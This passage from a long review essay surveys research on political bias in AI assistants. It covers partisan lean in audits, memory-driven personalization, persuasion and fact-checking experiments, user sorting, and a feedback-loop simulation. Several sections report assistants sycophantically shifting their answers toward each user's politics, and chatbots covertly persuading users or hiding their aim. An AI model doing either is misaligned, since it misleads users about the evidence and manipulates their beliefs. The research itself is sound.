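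Their better evidence comes from asking the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker stated no identity, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. Most models also guessed that an unidentified asker was a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary audits partly measure how models respond to the people who audit them.

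The lean hardly changed when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, the largest of these shifts was less than a tenth of the shift when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The leftward lean therefore seems to be what most people get if they reveal nothing about their politics, and not just an adjustment for academics.

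*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* avoids the problem of the ambiguous opening sentence by using 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their views through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, assigned the views at random and fixed the design in advance. The users never named a party, but the systems generally placed them correctly on a left-right scale. On abortion, four of the six systems behaved as follows.

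| System | Response to questions about abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Takes a position with most users and moves it towards each user's own |
| Grok 4.3 | Moves towards conservatives, gives liberals centrist answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Takes a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without moving towards their views |
| Gemma 4 | Declines to take a position with anyone |

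GPT-5.5 gave the most left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test, where the asker was anonymous. A conservative who chose it for an opposing view because of that test could have found that it agreed with her about abortion. Grok would also have agreed with her, while a liberal who consulted Grok for an opposing view would have got something closer to the middle. Grok even adjusted its answers on gun control to suit the user, who hadn't mentioned the subject.

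An average score would hide most of this. If a system gives liberals a pro-choice answer and conservatives a pro-life one, it gets the same average as a system that always gives a balanced answer. Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Users can't see such differences from their own conversations, so a liberal whom Claude refuses can't tell that it might have answered a conservative.

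Five of the six systems kept the same position for every user on climate change and on the evil of Nazism, and Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so those that refuse to take sides on abortion can adapt but have been trained or instructed not to. The systems therefore seem least likely to adapt where the evidence or moral consensus is strongest. There is no such consensus about how a housing bond would affect rents.

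Longer conversations may increase sycophancy. The same article cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. A user who tests an opposed assistant by arguing with it may therefore cause it to agree.

### In people's own accounts

Both of these experiments used scripted users and mostly reached the commercial models through the API. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports a study by Princeton researchers that used real people's ChatGPT accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the researchers recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent ChatGPT questions about the candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice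 with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), without being told which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT gives a slightly different answer every time, so the researchers compared the effect of memory with this ordinary variation. Switching memory on widened the gap in slant between two answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If slant scores followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move the median answer only to the 54th percentile. Few users would notice, and it wouldn't turn an opposed assistant into a like-minded one.

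Individual answers could move much further. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, got an answer rated neutral (0) without memory. With memory, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and got the most pro-Democratic rating possible (−3). The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or in the sources cited, so they think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise, which checking the facts or the links would not reveal.

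The researchers call their analysis preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. They relied on AI judges, although Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet accurately predict how people would perceive an answer. The true effect of personalization could be larger than measured, because even with memory off, a model often has access to a user's name and approximate location. The effect could be smaller for people who have never discussed politics with ChatGPT, since its memory would give it little to adapt to.

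Two differences in method help explain the contrast with Törnberg and Schimmel's large shifts. Their models had no information about the asker except her politics, which she stated in the same message, and they had to answer with a single letter. ChatGPT had to infer a person's politics from old conversations about other things, and it had room to present both sides. The Princeton figure therefore applies to someone who asks a plain question and leaves ChatGPT to draw on its memory of past conversations, and it is weak evidence about someone who begins by stating her party.

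### Agreement that looks like a concession

An assistant that adapts to its user is most misleading when she believes it is opposed to her view. Suppose the user who is 80% sure that the housing bond will lower rents has read that an assistant leans towards no, and knows that it bluffs when it lacks the answer. A "yes" from such a source is normally conclusive, so she becomes certain if she hears one.

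But if the assistant has picked up her view and sometimes agrees with her regardless of the truth, its "yes" is weaker evidence. The figures below assume that the assistant knows the answer half the time and otherwise behaves as she expects.

| How often the assistant simply agrees with her | How sure she should be after a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 5% of the time | 98% |
| 20% of the time | 92% |
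| 50% of the time | 86% |
| Always | 80% |

An assistant that adapts slightly to its user does little harm. If it adapts a lot, the user believes that an opponent has conceded when the assistant has only repeated her own view. Her vote on the bond doesn't change, because she was going to vote yes anyway, but she stops looking and may never reach the source that would have proved her wrong.

The same problem arises when she consults an opposed assistant that slants by omission, to see whether it has proof that the bond will fail. If it withholds that proof to match her view, she takes the lack of proof as mild reassurance, and her confidence that the bond won't fail rises from 80% to 89%, although she has learned nothing. Her chance of voting correctly stays at 80%, but she thinks that consulting the assistant raised it to 90%.

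On the evidence so far, conservatives are more exposed to this mistake than progressives. They have good reason to think that most assistants lean left, so agreement from one seems like a concession. But the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment adapted most to conservatives. Progressives are less likely to be fooled, since they know that most assistants share their leanings, but they have trouble finding one that doesn't.

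A user can reduce the risk by switching memory off, starting a new conversation and leaving her own view out of the question. She can also use the auditors' method of asking twice, once as a supporter of the bond and once as an opponent. The assistant's agreement means more if it gives the same evidence both times. If the evidence changes, she should read both answers before deciding.

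## What talking to a slanted assistant does to belief

People who ask an assistant about politics usually don't know which way it leans on their question. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how such a lean affects them. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and gave each a chatbot with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. They didn't tell the participants that their chatbot might be biased. Participants could ask it whatever they liked and sent about five messages on average.

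### A lean the user doesn't know about

In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure policies before and after asking the chatbot about them. Liberals tend to support one of the policies (such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law) and conservatives the other (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage).

On the conservative policies, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour, compared with those who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger shift against. On the liberal policies, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger shift against in both parties. The neutral chatbot had already moved both parties in favour of these policies, perhaps because a plain description of a wildlife law is enough to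 make it sound sensible, so the liberal chatbot added nothing.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version. The table shows how each service's average share changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot leaned against the participant's party.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
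|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Each group moved more than 8% of the budget towards the other side's priorities after a short conversation. Almost half of the participants had asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, so it isn't surprising that they took some of its advice. All three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but the conservative version talked more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. A budget has no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot led participants away from their own priorities or helped them think of something they would otherwise have missed.

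Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people from it. Of the participants with a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and those of the others. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people moved somewhat less, but the link was clear only for Democrats discussing conservative policies. Their knowledge may not be the reason, since people who know about AI differ from others in many ways. With about 50 people from each party using each version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of noticing the bias or of knowing about AI. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

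In everyday use, an assistant with a hidden slant rarely gets a good opportunity to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 people use a custom-built assistant for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, some people's assistants began to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by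 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The hidden campaign had little effect partly because 40% of its targets never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Those who did see the arguments met them as passing remarks in chats about something else, and they changed their views much less than people in the open conversation.

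This is less reassuring for someone researching a ballot measure. She raises the subject herself and asks for arguments, so her conversation is more like the open one, in which people could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and still changed their views. Conversations like hers are a small part of assistant use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026.

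### Fact-checks from the left and the right

Opinions about basic income can change without becoming more or less accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) instead tested beliefs about recent political headlines known to be true or false. The 705 American participants each rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a scale from 1 to 5, then asked a chatbot about each one and rated it again. Half of the headlines were true, and the true and false headlines each included equal numbers favouring each party.

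The study used two chatbots, both running on GPT-5.1 with web search. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles, cite fact-checking services such as Snopes where possible, and begin each answer with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable". Participants saw a list of example outlets for each chatbot but no statement of its politics.

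In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots, checking four headlines with each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot for all eight headlines, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the one that matched their politics.

Both chatbots were usually correct. Across the two experiments, the left-leaning one correctly labelled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones. The right-leaning one correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict.

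| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict from the chatbot lowered participants' trust in the headline about as much as a correct one raised it. Participants resisted wrong verdicts better when the headline was false, but their trust in it still rose. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot in between, so some of the change could come from being asked again. That can't be the main reason, because trust rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

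He and colleagues detected no difference between politically opposed and like-minded chatbots in how much they reduced participants' trust in false headlines. They measured political distance as the gap between a participant's own politics and where she placed the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

Perceived political distance did matter for some true headlines in the first experiment. When the headline favoured the other party, a correct verdict raised trust less if the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant rather than only moderately distant. The difference was fairly small and didn't appear in the second experiment, but most people there had chosen a like-minded chatbot, so there were few distant ones to compare.

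A careful user would allow for the slant of a chatbot that bluffs. When a left-leaning chatbot says a headline is true, a conservative should give that verdict less weight if the headline helps Democrats and more if it helps Republicans. Participants leaned slightly this way in the researchers' statistical model, but a direct comparison found no reliable difference. A conservative should also be sceptical when the chatbot calls a headline that helps Republicans false, but participants showed no sign of this scepticism.

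So participants discounted an opposed chatbot in only one of the situations where the theory recommends it, and even there they did worse as a result, because the chatbots were not misleading them. The chatbots' slant was mostly in their sources and wording, while their verdicts drew on many of the same fact-checkers. The experiments are good evidence that people will accept a correction from the other side's chatbot, but weaker evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot whose politics determine its verdicts.

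In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether users notice when an assistant is usually wrong. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others.

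When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. The researchers had chosen questions that people find hard, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against, as is often true of voters deciding on a housing bond.

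### Warning people about the lean

Someone could warn users about a slant they can't detect themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

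Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Others read this and a stronger message about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A third group read only that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and a fourth read nothing.

| Warning | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale from 0 to 4) |
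|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 points |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 points |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had held their belief firmly, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34% to 22%. The general warning about bias had no detectable effect.

Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. This fits the idea that they were defending their side, but they could also have been checking a suspect source more carefully.

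The warnings were accurate, but they gave the two parties opposite impressions of the same assistant. According to the study's preprint, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A user who hears only true things about an assistant's politics can therefore still get its lean wrong.

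Even a user who correctly identifies an assistant's lean still has to work out which answers to doubt. A Republican who supports rent control and believes that ChatGPT leans left should find its case against rent control more convincing because it goes against that lean, just as an objection to a war is more convincing from a hawk. But the warnings weakened the correction whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the person's party. People seem to have become more suspicious of everything the assistant told them, including arguments that went against its supposed lean.

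Suspicion of that kind protects people from false claims at the cost of true ones. The fact-checking results give a rough idea of the balance. At its worst, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80% of true headlines. Even if all its other verdicts on true headlines had been "false", trust in a true headline would have changed on average by

0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 = 0.55 points.

A warning that halved people's reaction to every verdict would cut this gain to 0.28 points. The warning would help only if the chatbot called more than about half of true headlines false. A general warning is therefore a poor remedy for a slanted assistant unless the assistant mostly misleads.

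Halving is a realistic assumption. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to chatbots that mostly argued against their political views. Some participants first read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. Reading this reduced the shift in their views by 48% without significantly lowering their trust in AI in general. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take had no detectable additional effect.

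*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot campaigning for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. The label probably didn't reduce the effect because, even without it, at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI.

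DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning may have failed because it presented bias as a flaw that developers try to correct. Orchinik and Rand's warning said that a model can have motives, and people may resist a source more when they think it wants something from them than when they think it is imperfect. But the experiments also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

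In both experiments where persuasion fell by half, the chatbots argued about contested policies, so we can't count a smaller shift in opinion as a gain or a loss in accuracy. Orchinik and Rand accept that researchers still need to find warnings that make people more discerning instead of more sceptical of everything.

### Informed or persuaded

Researchers need correct answers to tell whether an assistant has informed people or only persuaded them. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for ordinary assistants, from British trials with 2,858 participants. In the main trial, 1,147 people researched two of four political topics, such as immigration and climate change, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots. They rated their agreement with true and false statements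 about all four topics before and after the research.

After researching a topic, people believed true statements about it more and false ones less, by similar amounts whether they used chatbots or search. The changes were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots are as effective as search, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either.

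People's political opinions also moved in a progressive direction after they researched a topic, again by about the same amount with chatbots as with search. A user who moves left after consulting an assistant therefore hasn't necessarily encountered a slant specific to that assistant. She might have moved just as far using search, either because of what the evidence shows or because search results lean the same way.

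In further trials with 1,711 people, some participants used a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Their beliefs in true and false statements changed no differently from those of people using the ordinary version. This result can be reconciled with the large effects of persuasive chatbots found elsewhere. The persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the average. The trial also tested whether people ended up believing more falsehoods, not whether they moved towards the chatbot's side.

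The other experiments vary in how well they can separate the two.

| Experiment | What changed | Standard for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Opinions on obscure policies, shares of a budget | None |
| Velez and colleagues | Support for a universal basic income | None |
| Orchinik and Rand | Political attitudes | None |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Support for policies | None |
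| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic beliefs | The consensus of academic economists |
| He and colleagues | Trust in headlines | Fact-checkers and news agencies |
| Jones and colleagues | Answers to reasoning questions | Known answers |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Agreement with true and false statements | Published evidence |

The economists' consensus is the least certain of these standards. DiGiuseppe and Robison counted among the misconceptions the belief that the government should cut spending in hard times as a household does, but this is partly a judgement about what governments ought to do. A person who gave it up agreed more with the experts but was not necessarily closer to the truth.

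Where answers could be judged against a clear standard, an accurate assistant usually left people better informed and an inaccurate one left them worse informed, often without their noticing. The assistant's politics mattered much less. For a user choosing an opposed assistant, how often it is right therefore matters more than how far its values are from hers. None of these experiments shows whether people made better decisions by their own standards. The mayor's budget experiment came closest, but Fisher and colleagues had no independent measure of what each participant wanted the city to achieve.

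### Warmer feelings, unchanged opinions

Talking to an assistant can also change how people feel about the other party without changing their minds on an issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and describe their view of it. Each then had a short conversation with a chatbot that spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers varied the chatbot's party and opinion separately, which is hard to do with human partners because people can usually guess many of someone's views from their party.

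At the start, participants' feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other differed by an average of 47.5 points. The table compares each group with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Difference in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | 5.3 points smaller | Warmer towards the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | 3.1 points smaller | Cooler towards their own party |
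| Other party, disagrees | 3.0 points smaller | Warmer towards the other party |

The last result is the least secure. It disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, and the researchers suspect it came partly from the chatbot's polite tone. That matters here because, of the three chatbots, the one from the other party that disagrees is most like an ordinary opposed assistant. The clearer reductions in affective polarization came from chatbots whose opinions didn't match those expected of their party.

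That link also helps explain why people's own views didn't change. If a Democrat who opposes tariffs meets a Republican who opposes them too, the meeting gives her no reason to change her mind about tariffs, but it does give her a reason to doubt that all Republicans disagree with her. Participants who talked to an agreeing member of the other party also came to see the two parties as closer on the issue, by 9.6 points out of 100. A disagreeing chatbot did give people reasons to reconsider, but on average their views became neither more moderate nor more extreme. These participants had chosen issues that mattered to them, whereas Fisher and colleagues asked theirs about obscure policies.

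Kim and colleagues point out that people often exaggerate how extreme the other party is, so seeing the parties as closer may have made participants more accurate. But a chatbot playing a Republican is not evidence of what real Republicans think, because it would have given the same impression even if the parties really had been far apart.

When the researchers asked again at least four weeks later, all but one of the effects had disappeared. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still felt further from their party on the issue. They had also been the least satisfied with the conversation, rating it 0.8 points lower on a five-point scale than people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion.

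## Which assistants people choose, and whether that drives assistants apart

A user who dislikes an assistant's answers can switch to a rival or rate the answers poorly. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, argue that these two reactions can reinforce each other. If Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, and each company trains its assistant on its own users' ratings, the assistants will diverge, which gives people more reason to choose by party. The paper calls this the "centrifugal alignment spiral". It requires that people choose assistants by politics, that their ratings change the assistants, and that users notice the change and act on it.

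### Who picks which assistant

The best evidence of sorting comes from an experiment by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, which Törnberg and colleagues summarise. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one, knowing that accurate answers would earn them money. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one. The tasks differed in other ways, so payment may not have caused the wider gap, but it didn't prevent sorting.

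People were also loyal, with 71% returning to a system they had preferred earlier, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The loyalty values that Törnberg and colleagues report correspond to return rates of about 77% among participants who saw the systems' brand names and 65% among those who saw neutral labels. Brand names therefore strengthened loyalty, but most people returned to the same system even without them.

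The experiment shows that assistants can attract different audiences, but not that people value agreement above accuracy. Choosing a like-minded source can be sensible, as it can be for Fox News viewers.

The sorting was also modest. If there were only two assistants, a 20-point gap would mean about 60% of each party chose the one closer to its politics. Sorting was stronger in the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, where 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives chose the chatbot that leaned their way. Three quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one. If the three groups were equally large, conservatives would make up 64% of the right-leaning chatbot's users, and liberals only 44% of the left-leaning one's. A right-leaning assistant might therefore get more one-sided feedback than a left-leaning one.

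Sorting also happens outside experiments. Users of X can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post to ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots answer on X, so the politics of its users as a whole can't explain the difference.

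But these requests are public, and some are for show. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used an AI model to classify a later set of requests to Grok, and the model labeled 24% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Someone who wants to embarrass another user might tag the bot her own followers trust, even if she consults a different one in private.

The two bots have different audiences, but they don't usually give opposite answers. Renault and colleagues found that they agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and that one said "true" and the other "false" on 13.6%. Wack and Warren found that a Perplexity model agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures are higher partly because they exclude Grok's mixed verdicts and posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. Wack and Warren also cite a later version of Renault's study in which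 professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59% of the time, so many of the bots' disagreements may be about hard cases rather than politics.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when people knew Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's did not.

A company can be more popular with one party while its assistant leans towards the other. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. Yet OpenAI's model gave the most left-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test. If Republicans chose ChatGPT because they liked the company, their ratings of its answers would move a left-leaning assistant towards the centre. Choosing assistants by company reputation could therefore make the assistants'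 political leanings more similar.

Some party differences in AI use have little to do with politics. *The Politics of AI*, an analysis of Gallup data, finds that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. These figures measure whether people use AI, not which assistant they use, but people's jobs could similarly shape a particular assistant's audience.

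### Training two copies on opposite audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether different audiences would change an assistant by training two copies of the same model, one on ratings from simulated Democrats and the other on ratings from simulated Republicans. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that Democrats and Republicans had answered very differently, and had the model write eight answers to each question, each picking one of the listed options. Fifty simulated users per question then compared the answers. Each user preferred answers that picked the option most popular in her party and rejected those that picked the least popular.

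For one copy, 90% of these users were Democrats, and for the other, 90% were Republicans. A training method called direct preference optimization then made each copy more likely to give the answers its users preferred and less likely to give those they rejected. The researchers tested both copies on 160 new questions that also divided the parties, without indicating who was asking.

| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers (average of five runs) |
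|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, at least for these models.

Its size is much less certain. With gentler training, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8%. The percentages in the table also make the copies look further apart politically than they were, because two different answers can be about equally popular with Democrats. Törnberg and colleagues therefore measured how much more popular each chosen answer was with Democrats than with Republicans. Their estimates of how strongly the models responded to training imply that the copies differed by only about 2 to 5 percentage points on this measure, even with the stronger training.

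Ratings on one subject sometimes changed answers on another. When the researchers removed a whole subject, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the Qwen copies still differed on about 40% of the questions about it, and the differences still followed party lines. Mistral showed this pattern consistently only for economic policy and welfare, and GPT-OSS's differences varied in direction. A company that checked only the subjects its users had rated could therefore miss some of the drift.

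Törnberg and colleagues also tested a remedy on a smaller Qwen model. They replaced some of each copy's partisan users with users drawn from the whole survey population.

| Share of users drawn from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

They ran each condition once. In a related test with the same settings as the first row, the copies differed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%, so chance can move these figures by about 5 points. The differences between neighbouring rows are therefore uncertain, but the fall from 31.9% to 3.8% is far too large to be chance.

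Pooling ratings is harder across companies. A company whose users nearly all belong to one party needs ratings from its rivals' users, but Törnberg and colleagues note that companies have commercial reasons not to share them. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the pool should represent.

### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues then combined choice and training in a simulation with 5,000 users and four assistants. Each has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Users cluster around −0.4 and 0.4, and the assistants start close to zero. In each cycle, every user chooses an assistant, with probabilities proportional to

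exp(−α × distance between user and assistant + loyalty bonus),

where α is how much users care about political fit, and the bonus applies only to the assistant they used last time. Each assistant then moves according to the rule

new position = old position + η × (average rating − old position) − λ × old position.

A user's rating is her position plus some random error, so an assistant's average rating is close to its users' average position. The parameter η is how strongly ratings change the assistant, and λ is how strongly the company pulls it back to the centre. The main simulation uses η = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and no loyalty bonus.

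The rule implies that an assistant moves outwards only if its users are, on average, further out than it is. Consider a simpler version with two assistants and every user at −0.4 or 0.4. If 60% of the right-leaning assistant's users are on the right, roughly as in the paid task, the average position of all its users is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08.

| Starting positions of the two assistants | Average position of the right-leaning assistant's users | Its position after one cycle |
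|---|---|---|
| −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.051 |
| −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.098 |

The same amount of sorting drives the assistants apart in the first row and brings them together in the second. Which row is closer to reality depends on how far apart people think the assistants are, and the choice experiment didn't measure that. Törnberg and colleagues therefore treat both distances as plausible, so their estimates include both growth and decline.

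In the simpler version, small differences grow when

0.4 × α > 1 + λ / η.

With the main simulation's settings, the spiral occurs only if α is above 3. The paid task suggests an α of about 4 if people saw the assistants as close together and about 2 if they saw them as twice as far apart. The main simulation uses 4, which is near the top of the plausible range. Increasing λ to 0.05 would raise the threshold to 5 and stop the spiral.

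If α is 4, the two assistants in the simpler version settle at about −0.26 and 0.26, and each draws 89% of its users from its own side. The 90/10 audiences in the training experiment are therefore closer to what a spiral might eventually produce than to today's audiences.

In the full simulation, the assistants mostly kept their starting order, so one that began slightly to the left of the others usually ended up furthest left. Randomly reassigning ratings among the assistants removed most of the divergence, even though people still chose by politics. Loyalty increased the divergence and could turn a borderline case into a spiral.

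The simulation assumes the third condition instead of testing it. Nobody has yet shown that people can notice the differences this training produces, or that they would switch assistants because of them. Törnberg and colleagues suggest offering people the two trained copies without labels and seeing which they choose.

### What holds assistants together

Real users may not reward partisan answers as consistently as the simulated ones did. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones, and Republicans the reverse, but that both liked neutral answers most. If ratings reflect that preference, both groups push their assistants towards neutral answers. The simulated users couldn't reward neutral answers, because every answer they saw had to pick one option.

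Hall warns in the essay that people's considered judgements may differ from what they enjoy in conversation. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback. The episode suggests that companies can undo such changes when they notice them. This drift also differed from the one in the simulation, because GPT-4o became more agreeable to everyone instead of moving towards one party.

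An assistant that agrees with each user can keep both audiences. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on ratings from both Democrats and Republicans and gave them each user's party. Mistral gave the two groups different answers on about 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen on only 3% to 4%. In the main experiment, Mistral's two copies had differed least and Qwen's most. Each model was run only once, so this is only a hint that personalization may partly replace divergence between companies.

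Shared sources also keep assistants similar, though not necessarily accurate. The Decoder suggests that Grok still leans left on many questions because it learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their outputs. Miyazaki and Hall trace five models' shared preference for the Japanese Communist Party to the party's unusually open website, since Japan's major news outlets block AI access. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that, in Sweden's 2026 election, the text six chatbots wrote tended towards the positions of the largest party, the Social Democrats. Only Grok's text was as close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats.

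Many people also choose an assistant for its price or its skill at other tasks, so each assistant's users are more politically mixed. In the simulation, a lean that all the assistants share fades because users from both sides pull the group towards the centre. Real assistants still leaned left in 2026, after years of use by people in both parties, which suggests that political feedback has been weak so far. The people who rate answers may be mostly on the left, or companies may make little use of political ratings.

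Companies can drive assistants apart much faster than users can. Brookings found that Grok was the only chatbot it tested that had changed much as politics in Washington shifted, and new instructions from xAI are a more likely cause than user ratings. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that GPT and Grok agreed in fewer than 10% of races in Convovo's test of candidate recommendations. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Grok relied partly on conservative sources and refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it couldn't search the web. Web searches and hidden instructions may therefore be enough to produce opposed assistants without a spiral.

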